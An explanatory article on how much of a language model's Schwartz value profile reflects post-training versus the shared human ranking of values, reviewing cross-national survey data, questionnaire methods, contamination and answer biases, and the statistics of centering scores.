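# How much of a language model's value profile is trained in, and how much is ordinary human consensus?

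## Value profiles, and how a language model gets one

A value profile is a set of scores, usually ten, for how important each basic value is to a person, a group or a language model. Psychologists have used questionnaires to measure people's value profiles for more than thirty years. More recently, researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most models rank benevolence (care for the people around you) high and power low. The companies that make these models train them to be helpful and avoid harm, which may explain the ranking.

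But schoolteachers answer the same way. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) averaged 77 samples of teachers from 56 nations, about 14,000 people, and found that benevolence ranked first and power last. A model could have picked up this ordinary human ranking from the enormous amount of human-written text it learns from, before any company tried to make it kind.

### The ten values

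The list of ten comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations and guide a person's life. Schwartz derived the ten from three requirements that all people face: the needs of the body, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival of groups. Conformity, for instance, is on the list because groups fall apart if their members never restrain themselves. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) sorts the ten into four higher-order groups.

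| Higher-order group | Value | Central goal |
|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence | The welfare of people one deals with often |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |
| Conservation | Conformity | Holding back impulses that would upset others or break social norms |
| Conservation | Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
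| Conservation | Security | Safety and stability for oneself and for society |
| Self-enhancement | Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement | Personal success by society's standards of competence |
| Openness to change | Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently |
| Openness to change | Stimulation | Novelty, excitement and challenge |
| Openness to change, partly self-enhancement | Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |

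Some adjacent values on the list are easy to confuse. Benevolence covers the people close to the respondent, while universalism extends to strangers and to nature. Achievement means demonstrating skill, and power means holding a dominant position, with or without demonstrated skill. The distinction between benevolence and universalism is hard to apply to a language model, which has no family or colleagues in the usual sense. Whether a term such as "values" means the same thing for a model as for a person is a general problem, which Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) call construct equivalence in *Large language model psychometrics*. They treat a model's values as a regular pattern in its answers and make no claim about an inner state behind them.

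Schwartz's theory has two parts. One is the *structure* of values, meaning which values are compatible and which conflict. Seeking success for oneself tends to get in the way of helping others, so achievement conflicts with benevolence, whereas achievement and power support each other. Schwartz places compatible values close together on a circle and conflicting values on opposite sides. The circle runs from universalism through benevolence, conformity and tradition, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction, and back to universalism. He reports evidence for this arrangement in samples from 67 nations.

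The *hierarchy* of values, which the schoolteacher puzzle is about, is their order of importance. A person who lives for money and a person who lives for charity have opposite hierarchies, but both may find that pursuing one gets in the way of the other, and in that respect they share a structure. So a model whose answers reproduce the human circle might still rank the ten values in an unusual order.

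### The two questionnaires

The older instrument, the Schwartz Value Survey, lists 56 or 57 abstract terms, such as wealth or honesty, each with a short explanation. Respondents first pick the terms that matter most and least to them, then rate every term as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). The scale is lopsided because people think of most values as good and seldom use the low end. A respondent's score for a value is the average of their ratings for the terms that belong to it. For example, the benevolence score is the average of the ratings for helpful, honest, forgiving, loyal and responsible.

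Schwartz designed the Portrait Values Questionnaire because people with little schooling found the survey hard. He describes it in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, his plan for the European Social Survey. Each item is a portrait of a person in a sentence or two. One of them, in paraphrase, describes someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things. The respondent rates how much this person is like them on a six-point scale, from "not like me at all" (1) to "very much like me" (6). A high rating on this item adds to the respondent's score for power. The common versions have 40 or 21 portraits. Schwartz's team simplified the wording until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel could follow it, and nothing in the portraits identifies values as the subject.

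Researchers usually want to know the relative importance of the values, but both instruments collect ratings, and a respondent can rate everything highly. Schwartz found that some people rate most values as very important, some stay in the middle of the scale, and some give high ratings to only a few. The scores are also fairly rough, so a small gap between two values in one profile deserves little weight. For the 40-item questionnaire, Schwartz reports an average reliability of 0.64, where 1 would mean that the items for a value agree perfectly.

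At least for people, there is good evidence that answers to value surveys are meaningful. Schwartz and Bardi cite studies that link survey scores to voting, choice of occupation and environmental behavior. They also cite evidence from Finland and Israel that people who like to present themselves well are no more likely than others to call values important.

### Putting a questionnaire to a model

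Researchers usually paste an item and its answer options into a prompt, record the model's rating, and average the ratings for each value. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) is one of many studies that use the 40-item portrait version. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave both portrait versions to eight open models, with the pronouns changed to "they". Because models are sensitive to the order of options, they presented the scale in both directions and averaged the results.

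They also tried a method that involves no ratings. They took real requests for advice or conversation, each with five prewritten replies, and calculated the probability each model assigned to each reply. Earlier work with 681 human raters had linked the replies to particular values. The models' profiles from the 40-item and 21-item questionnaires had an average rank correlation of 0.74, but the correlation between the 40-item profile and the reply-based profile was only 0.31. In the human data, people's questionnaire profiles did help predict which replies they identified with.

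In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) found even less agreement between the portrait questionnaire and values inferred from models' free answers. The rank correlation was about 0.04 across 14 model configurations. The scoring may explain part of this, since the five automatic methods they used to find values in text often disagreed about the same answer. Still, it is safest to read a questionnaire profile as a description of how a model answers questionnaires, and not to assume it also shows how the model would advise a user.

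### The stages of training

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes P(xₜ | x₍<ₜ₎), the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens before it. In *pretraining*, the model learns these probabilities from an Internet-scale collection of books, articles and websites. A model that has had only this training is a *base model*.

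Base models are hard to survey because they continue text. After a portrait and six options, a base model may produce an answer or just another portrait. Chetvergov and colleagues studied 35 configurations, 15 of them base models, and found that the base models often fail to return an answer in the required form. They record these failures as missing data, which is right because the lack of a usable answer doesn't show that a model ranks all values equally.

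*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers combine three main methods:

- In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model goes on predicting the next token, but now on example conversations in which a person or another model has written the assistant's replies.
- In *preference optimization*, the data are pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a mark for the better one. Training makes the better reply more probable relative to the worse.
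- In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own replies and a scoring procedure gives each one a reward. Training makes high-reward replies more probable. The reward may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right.

Values can enter at each point, through what the example writers wrote, what the judges preferred or what the scoring procedure rewarded. For example, if judges tend to favor the more polite of two replies, the model's conformity score might rise even though no one set out to teach conformity.

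### Where a profile can come from

One possible source of a model's value profile is human consensus in the pretraining text. If most people rank kindness above status, most of what they write, from advice columns to obituaries, will lean toward kindness, and a model that predicts such text well has learned that tendency.

The same text also contains the questionnaires and decades of articles on how people answer them. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models for knowledge of such questionnaires. On the 40-item portrait questionnaire, the models filled in a missing keyword correctly 57% of the time on average. They matched items to the value each item measures with an accuracy score (F1) of 0.91, compared with about 0.1 for guessing. When told to aim for a particular score on an item, they missed by 0.35 points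 on average, compared with 2.17 for random answers.

Not all of this is memory. When the models tried to reproduce whole items, their attempts were no closer to the originals than a plain definition of the value would have been. It is also easy to tell which value most portraits describe. Song and colleagues found that a small program that only compares the meanings of sentences could match more than three quarters of them to the right value. Whether a model remembers an item or only recognizes what it measures, it can give the answer that the literature would suggest.

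Habits of answering are a second source. Like people, models may favor one end of a scale or one position in a list. In Chetvergov and colleagues' study, the order of two options affected the choices of all 18 configurations with enough data to test. Ten leaned toward the first option and eight toward the second. Another habit is social desirability, the tendency to give the answer that makes the respondent look good. Schwartz wrote the portraits so that respondents would not have to think about values as such. That precaution does little with a model that can recognize an item about power, and Song and colleagues suspect that models use such cues to give the respectable answer.

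The third source is post-training, which is what people usually mean when they say that a model's values come from its training. It overlaps with the first source. The people who write example replies and judge between answers hold ordinary human values, so post-training may also pass on the human consensus. An ordinary value profile can therefore still come largely from post-training.

A single questionnaire result cannot separate these sources, because it records only their combined effect. In an invented example, a finished model averages 5.5 on benevolence and 2.0 on power, a gap of 3.5 points. The model could have reached this same profile in at least three ways. Its base model might already have had a gap of 3.4, in which case post-training added almost nothing. The base model might instead have given nearly the same answer to every item, with a gap of 0.3. Post-training would then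 account for most of the difference, although it may only have taught the model to respond to the content of a question. Or the base model might have had a gap of 2.0, and post-training made the model better at recognizing what an item measures and giving answers that look good, without changing the advice it gives.

The last case is plausible. Song and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that, with the original wording, post-training tied the ratings more closely to the value behind each portrait. The effect disappeared when they rewrote the portraits to make the values harder to recognize.

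### Different from people, or changed by post-training

Researchers need human samples to tell whether a model's value profile differs from the human average. To tell whether post-training produced the profile, they need the same model before post-training, or several training runs that differ only in their data. Answering one of these questions does not answer the other. A model may differ from people because its base model already did, perhaps because the people who write most of the text on the web are not typical of humanity. It may also match people closely only because post-training made its values more like theirs.

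In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and compared the results with those of about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. They used their own method to convert the answers into scores on Schwartz's ten values. Most models were farther from their closest country than any two countries were from each other. The researchers call this "a direct result of current alignment practices", alignment being the part of post-training meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. But the distance alone doesn't establish its cause, and answering habits could account for some of it. The scores appear to keep each respondent's overall level, since one of the five human types in the study is low on all ten values. If so, a model that rated everything highly would look unlike people for that reason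 alone.

Chetvergov and colleagues were more careful, and their design was better suited to the causal question. They compared base models with their post-trained versions in 13 families. The post-trained models followed the answer format better, but none of the five differences they tested remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and they did not conclude that tuning had any effect on values.

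## What human surveys show: a widely shared ranking of values

Schwartz and Bardi provide the fullest evidence on how people around the world rank the ten values. Their data cover schoolteachers, college students and the general public, from 63 nations in all.

They gave most weight to samples of adults from 13 nations, because these span all ages, occupations and levels of education. The samples varied in quality. Finland and France had large national samples, of 3,120 and 2,339 people, but the Chinese sample was 208 factory workers in Shanghai, the Dutch sample was employed men, and the South African sample was employed white people in Midrand. They used the teachers, along with about 19,000 students from 54 nations, as a check. Teachers were of particular interest because they pass values on to children.

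Everyone filled in the Schwartz Value Survey, in one of 39 language versions. Schwartz and Bardi averaged the ratings within each nation, then shifted each nation's scores to a common overall level of about 4, so that a national habit of giving high ratings would not affect the comparison. Every nation counts equally, whatever its population. The number in brackets in the table is the standard deviation between nations, or how far national averages typically lie from the overall mean.

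| Value | Adults, 13 nations | Teachers, 56 nations | Students, 54 nations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 (0.27) | 4.68 (0.28) | 4.59 (0.25) |
| Self-direction | 4.42 (0.27) | 4.45 (0.31) | 4.58 (0.31) |
| Universalism | 4.42 (0.18) | 4.41 (0.31) | 4.25 (0.29) |
| Security | 4.38 (0.42) | 4.25 (0.39) | 3.99 (0.36) |
| Conformity | 4.19 (0.47) | 4.17 (0.47) | 3.98 (0.48) |
| Achievement | 3.85 (0.39) | 3.85 (0.34) | 4.02 (0.30) |
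| Hedonism | 3.73 (0.52) | 3.41 (0.59) | 3.82 (0.65) |
| Stimulation | 3.08 (0.39) | 2.92 (0.41) | 3.43 (0.34) |
| Tradition | 2.85 (0.55) | 3.02 (0.45) | 2.73 (0.48) |
| Power | 2.35 (0.41) | 2.38 (0.55) | 2.39 (0.43) |

Benevolence comes first and power last in all three columns, but the sizes of the gaps matter more than the ranks. Among the adults, the top four values lie within 0.34 points of each other, and self-direction, universalism and security do not differ significantly. The gaps lower down are wide, and power is half a point below even tradition. A model that ranked universalism just above benevolence would therefore differ only slightly from the human average, while one that put power in the middle of its ranking would differ by about a point and a half.

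### How closely nations agree

An average can hide disagreement. If half the nations put power first and the other half put it last, power would end up in the middle of a ranking that no nation holds. Schwartz and Bardi therefore compared each nation with the average of the other nations in its set. They left the nation itself out of that average so that it would not be correlating partly with itself. For nation j, the Pearson correlation is

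rⱼ = Σ(xᵥ − x̄)(mᵥ − m̄) / √[Σ(xᵥ − x̄)² × Σ(mᵥ − m̄)²]

where xᵥ is the nation's score for value v, mᵥ is the average score of the other nations, x̄ and m̄ are the means of those two profiles, and the sums run over the ten values. The result is 1 if the two profiles rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

The correlations for the 13 nations averaged 0.92, ranging from 0.80 in Chile to 0.97 among white South Africans. The averages were 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. When Schwartz and Bardi gave eight world regions equal weight to correct for uneven coverage of the world, the teachers' ranking stayed the same.

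A correlation measures only the pattern of highs and lows, so a nation whose gaps between values were all twice as wide as everyone else's would still have a correlation of 1. Because each correlation is calculated from just ten numbers, a few very low ones can strongly affect it.

### Nations that put conformity first

Some nations fit the shared ranking poorly. Students in Uganda had the lowest correlation with the average profile, 0.57, so the two share only about a third of their variance (0.57² ≈ 0.32). Fiji (0.62), Nigeria (0.64), Ghana (0.66) and the Philippines (0.69) had the next lowest correlations. In all the black African samples, both teachers and students ranked conformity first and self-direction unusually low. Students in Fiji and the Philippines showed the same pattern.

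The difficulty of the survey may explain part of the mismatch. In six samples, from Fiji, Namibia, Nigeria, Thailand and Uganda, the answers did not clearly separate several of the values. But random answers would not repeatedly produce the same alternative ranking, and African nations' rankings correlated more strongly with their regional average (0.92 for teachers and 0.94 for students) than with the worldwide average (0.80 and 0.73).

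The regional comparison also helps test whether nations agree simply because they copy their neighbors. If they did, nations should resemble their own region more than the world. Outside Africa, the regional correlations were higher by only 0.01 on average.

Schwartz and Bardi suggest that large households explain the African pattern. Households in those nations averaged more than ten members, often from several generations, and had little privacy. Such households depend on rules and obedience, and children in them have few chances to develop independent habits. Low industrialization is a weaker explanation, because teachers in France and Switzerland, which are industrialized, also fit the shared ranking poorly, at 0.74 and 0.73. The household explanation is plausible, but Schwartz and Bardi proposed it after seeing the data and did not test it separately.

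The consensus is broad but not universal. The 13 nations include no black African sample, so the 0.92 figure leaves out the largest known exceptions.

### Singapore and the United States against the norm

Any single profile should be read against the shared ranking. Schwartz and Bardi compare this to a personality test on which a man scores 99 for neuroticism and 105 for conscientiousness. Most people score lower than he does on neuroticism and higher on conscientiousness, so he is more neurotic and less conscientious than most, even though his conscientiousness score is the higher of the two.

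They apply the same reasoning to 149 teachers in Singapore and to about 1,700 students at five American universities. The table shows each group's scores and how far each score is above or below the worldwide average for teachers or students.

| Value | Singapore teachers | Difference from teachers worldwide | US students | Difference from students worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.67 | −0.01 | 4.70 | +0.11 |
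| Self-direction | 3.97 | −0.48 | 4.37 | −0.21 |
| Universalism | 4.25 | −0.16 | 3.77 | −0.48 |
| Security | 4.71 | +0.46 | 3.86 | −0.13 |
| Conformity | 4.56 | +0.39 | 4.18 | +0.20 |
| Achievement | 3.60 | −0.25 | 4.54 | +0.52 |
| Hedonism | 2.91 | −0.50 | 4.52 | +0.70 |
| Stimulation | 2.78 | −0.14 | 3.53 | +0.10 |
| Tradition | 3.58 | +0.56 | 2.87 | +0.14 |
| Power | 2.47 | +0.09 | 2.67 | +0.28 |

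The Singapore teachers are more conservative than other teachers. Their scores for security, conformity and tradition are each about one standard deviation above the average for teachers, and their score for self-direction is 1.5 standard deviations below it. Their ranking alone makes them look caring, because they put security first and benevolence a close second, and they seem to reject power. But their benevolence score is exactly average for teachers, and their low score for power is ordinary. Tradition ranks only seventh in their list, yet it is the value on which they exceed other teachers the most.

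The American students rank benevolence first, but students nearly everywhere rate it highly, and the Americans are only slightly above average. Their universalism is 1.7 standard deviations below the average for students worldwide, which suggests unusually little concern for people outside their own circle. Their achievement score is 1.7 standard deviations above average, and their hedonism score is 1.1 above. They rank power last, as is usual, but rate it 0.7 standard deviations higher than students worldwide do. A language model could likewise rank power last and still rate it higher than people do.

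The American and Singaporean groups each correlate 0.89 with the average of the other nations, so a high correlation leaves room for large differences. For the Americans, most of the agreement is on the values rated least important. Recalculating from the published means without stimulation, tradition and power lowers the American correlation to about 0.22. It lowers Singapore's only to about 0.83, partly because the teachers there share the usual low rating of hedonism. A model that correlates 0.89 with the human average would therefore need the same check before anyone called its values ordinary.

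### Explaining the agreement

Schwartz and Bardi tested whether the ranking depends on the terms in the survey. Power, for example, might come last because "wealth" and "authority" sound bad, and other terms for the same goal might do better. They randomly split the terms for each value into two halves, creating two shorter surveys. They then scored the ten values on each half, using average ratings from 49 samples, and correlated the two sets of scores. Over twenty random splits, the correlation averaged 0.82 after a correction for the shorter length, and it never fell below 0.70.

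So the ranking does not depend on the choice of a few terms. But both halves come from the same list, so the test could not detect a slant in the list as a whole. A study of 200 Israeli students gives better evidence on that point. Their average scores from the survey correlated 0.95 with those from a new and very different questionnaire.

Schwartz and Bardi think the ranking reflects what societies need to function. Above all, people in families and other close groups have to cooperate. People also have to work hard and find new solutions to problems. They need some freedom to satisfy their own desires, or they will stop contributing to the group.

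Each value's rank depends on how well it serves these needs. Benevolence directly supports cooperation, and families teach it early. Self-direction leads to new ideas and satisfies the individual, usually without harming others. Conformity and security prevent conflict but discourage new ideas and frustrate people's own wishes, so they rank in the middle. Hedonism and stimulation do little for the group, but they rank above power because enjoying oneself harms others less than dominating them does.

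Tradition fits this explanation less easily, because it helps hold groups together yet ranks near the bottom. Schwartz and Bardi argue that tradition mostly concerns beliefs and symbols, which affect other people less than everyday conduct does. That may be right, but an explanation that draws on three needs could probably have fit several other rankings too. Schwartz and Bardi themselves call the explanation tentative.

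Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, focuses on the individual instead. It holds that people find close relationships and autonomy satisfying in themselves, but not money, fame or power. The theory therefore also predicts that people will rank benevolence and self-direction high and power low, so we can't tell from the ranking which account is correct, and both may be. The social account gives another reason to expect the ranking in a model's training text, because adults teach these values partly in words.

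People may also rank values this way because they know which answers are respectable. Schwartz and Bardi agree that the top values are socially desirable, and think societies get people to hold useful values by approving of them. But they deny that the ranking comes from respondents trying to look good, again citing the lack of a consistent link between self-presentation and value ratings.

This reply relies on comparing people with one another, so it can detect only a bias that is stronger in some people than in others. If all respondents made themselves sound a little kinder by the same amount, the correlation with self-presentation would still be zero, and the average profile would still overstate their kindness.

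*The Perception of Family, City, and Country Values is often Biased* (2018) found that people's guesses about the values of others in their society were biased in favor of themselves and their families, and concluded that other people's values are more selfless than many believe. But the apparent bias could also arise if people described themselves too generously. Language models learn from text in which people describe both themselves and others, while the human baseline contains only self-reports.

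### Later surveys

Later studies with other questionnaires found much the same consensus. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analyzed three sets of data:

- the Schwartz Value Survey, with 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries
- the Portrait Values Questionnaire, with representative samples totaling 42,359 people in 19 European countries
- the World Values Survey, with representative samples totaling 84,887 people in 62 countries

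Countries agreed more than they disagreed about which values matter. Values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence were important everywhere, which gives self-determination theory some support. Only conformity seemed a good candidate for a value that people share within a culture but that differs between cultures. This fits the earlier exceptions, in which conformity ranked first.

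Fischer and Schwartz also ruled out two ways the agreement could be an illusion. One is response style, such as a habit of choosing high ratings. The other is the reference-group effect, in which people judge themselves against their neighbors, so people in a very obedient society may call their own obedience ordinary. If people everywhere did this, real differences between countries would disappear from the averages.

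*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2021) reports the largest test of the newest portrait questionnaire. Researchers around the world collected answers from 53,472 people between 2017 and 2020. The questionnaire has 57 portraits and divides the original ten values into 19 narrower ones. Scores are relative to each person's average rating, so a positive score means a value matters more to that person than their values do on average.

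The two kinds of benevolence ranked highest. In the median group, caring for people close to oneself scored 0.79 and being dependable scored 0.73. Two kinds of self-direction followed, at 0.60 and 0.58. Power over people (−1.40) and power over resources (−1.33) scored far below everything else, including tradition (−0.72).

The narrower values within universalism also scored differently. Concern for equality and justice scored 0.50 and tolerance 0.37, but protecting nature scored only −0.11, twelfth of the 19 values. Two respondents with the same overall universalism score may therefore care about different things.

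Schwartz and Cieciuch warn against using these figures as norms. Most of the groups were convenience samples, made up of people the researchers could easily reach. The data also failed a test called scalar invariance, which checks whether people with the same underlying values give the same ratings in different groups, so a difference between two countries' averages may come from translation or local ways of answering. Schwartz and Cieciuch still regard the order of values within each group as comparable. The human baseline is therefore good evidence that power ranks far below benevolence, but weak evidence about differences as small as a tenth of a point.

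The European Social Survey (2023) has included a 21-item version of the portrait questionnaire since it began in 2002–03, so researchers can also follow the ranking over time in Europe. Casanova's *Human Values* used the survey's data from 13 European Union countries between 2002 and 2018. Solidarity with friends, equality and freedom stood out at first, but the highest-ranked values later changed. Most of the data behind the 2001 averages date from 1988 to 1998, so the exact order of their highest values may no longer hold everywhere.

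### Similar averages, different people

All of this agreement is between group averages. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), which draws on findings from 82 countries, reports that most groups have a similar average ranking but that individuals differ substantially. Both can be true because opposite differences cancel out in an average. If one person rates power two points above the group average and another rates it two points below, the average of their two ratings equals the group average.

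Some of the variation follows age, sex and education. Schwartz examined European Social Survey answers from about 35,000 people in 20 countries. Older people cared more about tradition (a correlation of 0.33 with age) and less about stimulation (−0.37). Women rated benevolence somewhat higher than men did, and people with more education rated self-direction higher and conformity lower. But most of the variation has other sources. Even with a correlation of −0.37, age explains only about 14% of the differences in how much people value stimulation.

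The choice of human sample can therefore change the result of a comparison. Students and teachers have very similar average profiles (correlation 0.93), but students rate stimulation half a point higher. A model that scored 3.4 on stimulation on the same adjusted scale would match the average student but seem unusually adventurous compared with the average teacher.

Individual differences in values also correlate with differences in behavior. In an experiment that Schwartz describes, 90 students in Israel filled in the value survey and then played a game with an anonymous partner. Each student chose one of three ways to divide money. The cooperative choice meant giving up a little so that the partner received the most. Schwartz divided the students into four groups by splitting them at the median on benevolence and on power. Among those above the median on benevolence and below it on power,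 87% cooperated, compared with 35% to 43% in the other three groups.

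## Centering: correcting for how a respondent uses the rating scale

If one person rates every value a point higher than another person does, the two may have the same priorities and simply use the scale differently. Researchers usually remove such differences by *centering*, which means subtracting a respondent's average rating from each of their scores:

cᵥ = xᵥ − x̄

Here xᵥ is the respondent's score for value v, and x̄ is the mean of their ratings over all the items in the questionnaire.

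The four invented respondents below each rate four values, with one item per value. The last column shows each respondent's centered scores divided by the standard deviation of that respondent's ratings.

| Respondent | Benevolence | Self-direction | Conformity | Power | Mean | Centered scores | Centered and divided by spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | +1, 0, 0, −1 | +1.4, 0, 0, −1.4 |
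| B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | +1, 0, 0, −1 | +1.4, 0, 0, −1.4 |
| C | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | +2, 0, 0, −2 | +1.4, 0, 0, −1.4 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | −1, 0, 0, +1 | −1.4, 0, 0, +1.4 |

A and B differ by one point on every value, so they differ only in *elevation*, the average level of a profile, and centering makes them identical. A and C differ only in *scatter*, the spread of the scores around that level. Centering preserves this difference, but dividing the centered scores by their spread removes it. A and D differ in *shape*, the pattern of highs and lows, and remain different after both adjustments.

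### Choosing which average to subtract

A researcher can also subtract averages other than the respondent's own. Fischer and Milfont (2010), in *Standardization in psychological research*, classify the options by whose scores are averaged and by whether the researcher also divides by a measure of spread. In the formulas below, xᵢᵥ is respondent i's score for value v, sᵢ is the standard deviation of that respondent's scores, and a bar marks a mean.

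| Adjustment | Formula | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centering within a respondent | xᵢᵥ − x̄ᵢ | The respondent's elevation | Scatter and shape |
| Centering within a respondent and dividing by their spread | (xᵢᵥ − x̄ᵢ) / sᵢ | Elevation and scatter | Shape |
| Centering within a group, one value at a time | xᵢᵥ − x̄ᵥ | The group's average profile | Each member's differences from the group, including in elevation |
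| Centering within a group, all values together | xᵢᵥ − x̄ | The group's average elevation | The group's ranking of values and all differences between members |
| Double standardization | Center within each respondent, then subtract the group's average for each value | Each respondent's elevation and the group's average profile | Differences between a respondent's priorities and the group's |

Schwartz and Bardi's adjustment of each nation's scores to a common level was centering within a group, all values together.

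Subtracting a group's average for each value is a much stronger step, because it removes whatever the group's members have in common. Subtracting the average of fifty chatbots removes everything they share, including any effect post-training had on all of them, while subtracting the average of a group of people removes the shared human ranking.

*Ipsative Data* (Abdi, 2022) shows how much the choice can matter. "Ipsative", from the Latin for "self", describes scores that have meaning only relative to one person. Abdi analyzed an invented table of six raters and five stimuli in two ways. When he standardized each stimulus across raters, the main contrast was between a rater who gave scores of 18 to 20 and one who gave 3 to 5. When he standardized each rater's own scores, the main contrast was between raters with different tastes, and those two raters were on the same side of it because they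 preferred the same stimuli.

Schwartz prefers not to divide by a respondent's spread. In the European Social Survey's *ESS core questionnaire human values* (2023), he treats differences in spread as real, since some people distinguish more sharply among their values than others do. He adds that dividing by the spread magnifies errors in the answers. This effect is extreme for a model that answers almost everything alike. If nine of its scores are 4.0 and the tenth is 4.1, the tenth gets a standardized score of 3. If all ten are equal, the spread is zero and the score can't be calculated.

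Another reason not to divide by the spread is specific to language models. A model might rank values as people do but with wider gaps between them, as respondent C does compared with A, and dividing would hide this exaggeration.

### The human ranking survives centering

Centering does not show whether a profile is unusual. GESIS, a German social science institute, publishes averages from the European Social Survey of 2012, in which 54,673 people in 29 countries answered the 21-item portrait questionnaire. Their average scores for benevolence and power were 4.96 and 3.54 before centering, and +0.64 and −0.80 after it. (The published table lists the power figures in the row for security, but the averages for the individual portraits show that they belong to power.) The gap between the two values was 1.42 points before centering and 1.44 after it, a difference small enough to come from rounding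 and missing answers.

A model with centered scores of +0.64 for benevolence and −0.80 for power would therefore match the average European on both values. Centering corrects for how high the model rates values overall, but it doesn't remove the priorities that most people share, so a high centered benevolence score is still no evidence of special training.

Subtracting the mean of a profile's ten scores from each score doesn't change the profile's Pearson correlation with the human average, because the correlation formula already subtracts each profile's mean.

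Measures of distance do change. For two profiles x and y with ten scores each, the squared distance between them has two parts:

Σ(xᵥ − yᵥ)² = 10(x̄ − ȳ)² + Σ[(xᵥ − x̄) − (yᵥ − ȳ)]²

Centering removes the part of the distance that comes from elevation, which is how high a respondent's ratings are overall. If a model rates each of ten values exactly one point higher than the average person in some country, its distance from that country is √10, or about 3.2, before centering and zero after it. Elevation could therefore explain some of the distance that Zhang and colleagues found between models and countries.

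### Does a high average rating mean anything?

Schwartz argues for centering because people usually have to choose between values, so their behavior depends on how important one value is to them relative to another. Someone who rates both achievement and benevolence 6 faces much the same conflict between pursuing a promotion and caring for a sick friend as someone who rates both 4. Schwartz accepts that ratings also measure absolute importance, which rankings cannot, but thinks researchers usually want to know relative priorities.

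GESIS similarly recommends centered scores for comparing people or groups and for correlating a value with something else. For factor analysis, or for a regression that includes several values at once, it recommends raw scores, because those methods themselves correct for scale use. Another option is to keep the raw scores and include each person's mean rating as a control variable, which Schwartz describes as the most common correction.

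*Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?* (Borg and Bardi, 2016) argues that a respondent's mean rating may be informative, because a person who rates many values as very important may be more guided by values in general ("value-guidedness"). In all six samples studied, which ranged from 69 British students to the 54,673 Europeans in the 2012 survey, the mean rating correlated almost perfectly (0.978 to 0.995) with the first principal component, the single dimension that captures the most variation in people's scores. That dimension accounted for 27% to 46% of the variation, so centering removes much of the difference between respondents.

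They then tested whether the mean rating predicted anything in the European data. It correlated with having a sense of direction in life (0.22), optimism (0.21) and feeling positive about oneself (0.24). Centering weakened the correlations between particular values and these outcomes. For example, the correlation between benevolence and a sense of direction fell from 0.19 to 0.04. But religiousness has more to do with one particular value, and centering hardly changed its correlation with tradition (0.33 raw, 0.30 centered). Its correlation with the mean rating was only 0.11.

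These results are consistent with value-guidedness but don't prove it. The well-being scores also come from self-ratings, and most of the questions have an obviously favorable end. People who tend to choose the favorable end of any scale would have both a high mean value rating and high well-being scores. A link with an outcome that isn't self-rated would be stronger evidence. Borg and Bardi conclude that it is premature to discard the mean routinely, and they leave open whether researchers should center.

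In *Caveats of non-ipsatization of basic values*, the sociologist Maksim Rudnev (2021) examined what goes wrong when researchers do not center. Rudnev points out that centering is tied to the definition of values, since Schwartz defines them partly by their order of importance. Rudnev also compared centered and uncentered scores in a simulation, where the true value scores are known. Centering gave more accurate scores when the data contained a common factor, meaning something that pushes all of a person's ratings up or down together. The exception was when the values themselves were consistently and positively correlated.

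*Caveats of Non-Ipsatization of Basic Values* (Rudnev, 2020), an earlier version, reports that raw scores were biased when the common factor varied a lot compared with the specific values, and when the values were negatively correlated with each other. Centered scores were more biased when the values were positively correlated with each other or with the common factor. Researchers have interpreted the common factor as a response style, social desirability, a general level of motivation, or an obstacle to reading ratings as preferences. Rudnev writes that nobody has shown that any one of these explains it alone, and concludes that no general advice is possible and that each study needs its own theory of the common factor.

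It is hard to tell which of Rudnev's conditions holds in real data. According to Schwartz's theory, some values conflict, which favors centering. But in Borg and Bardi's samples, between 76% and 100% of the correlations among raw value scores were positive. This could mean the values really go together, or that a common factor inflates all the correlations.

The case for centering is stronger for language models than for people. Borg and Bardi's alternative requires a respondent's mean rating to be related to how much values guide that respondent, and so far there is little reason to expect this of models. There is, however, good evidence that models differ greatly in how they use rating scales. Publishing the mean rating alongside the centered scores still has no drawback, and it lets readers judge for themselves.

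### Scores that must sum to zero

Centered scores are not independent of each other. If a researcher centers ten scores on their own mean, they always sum to zero, and when one rises, at least one other has to fall. (If the researcher centers on the mean of all the items, and some values have more items than others, the sum is only close to zero.)

In the following invented example, training raises a model's benevolence rating by one point and changes nothing else.

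| Value | Raw score before | Raw score after | Centered before | Centered after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5.0 | 6.0 | +1.0 | +1.9 |
| Power | 3.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | −1.1 |
| Each of the other eight | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

The model's answers about power haven't changed, but its centered power score has fallen because its mean rating rose from 4.0 to 4.1. The effect is small here because only one value changed. If training had raised five values by a point each, the mean would have risen by half a point, and the centered power score would have fallen from −1.0 to −1.5. A researcher who looked only at the centered scores might report that training had lowered the model's rating of power.

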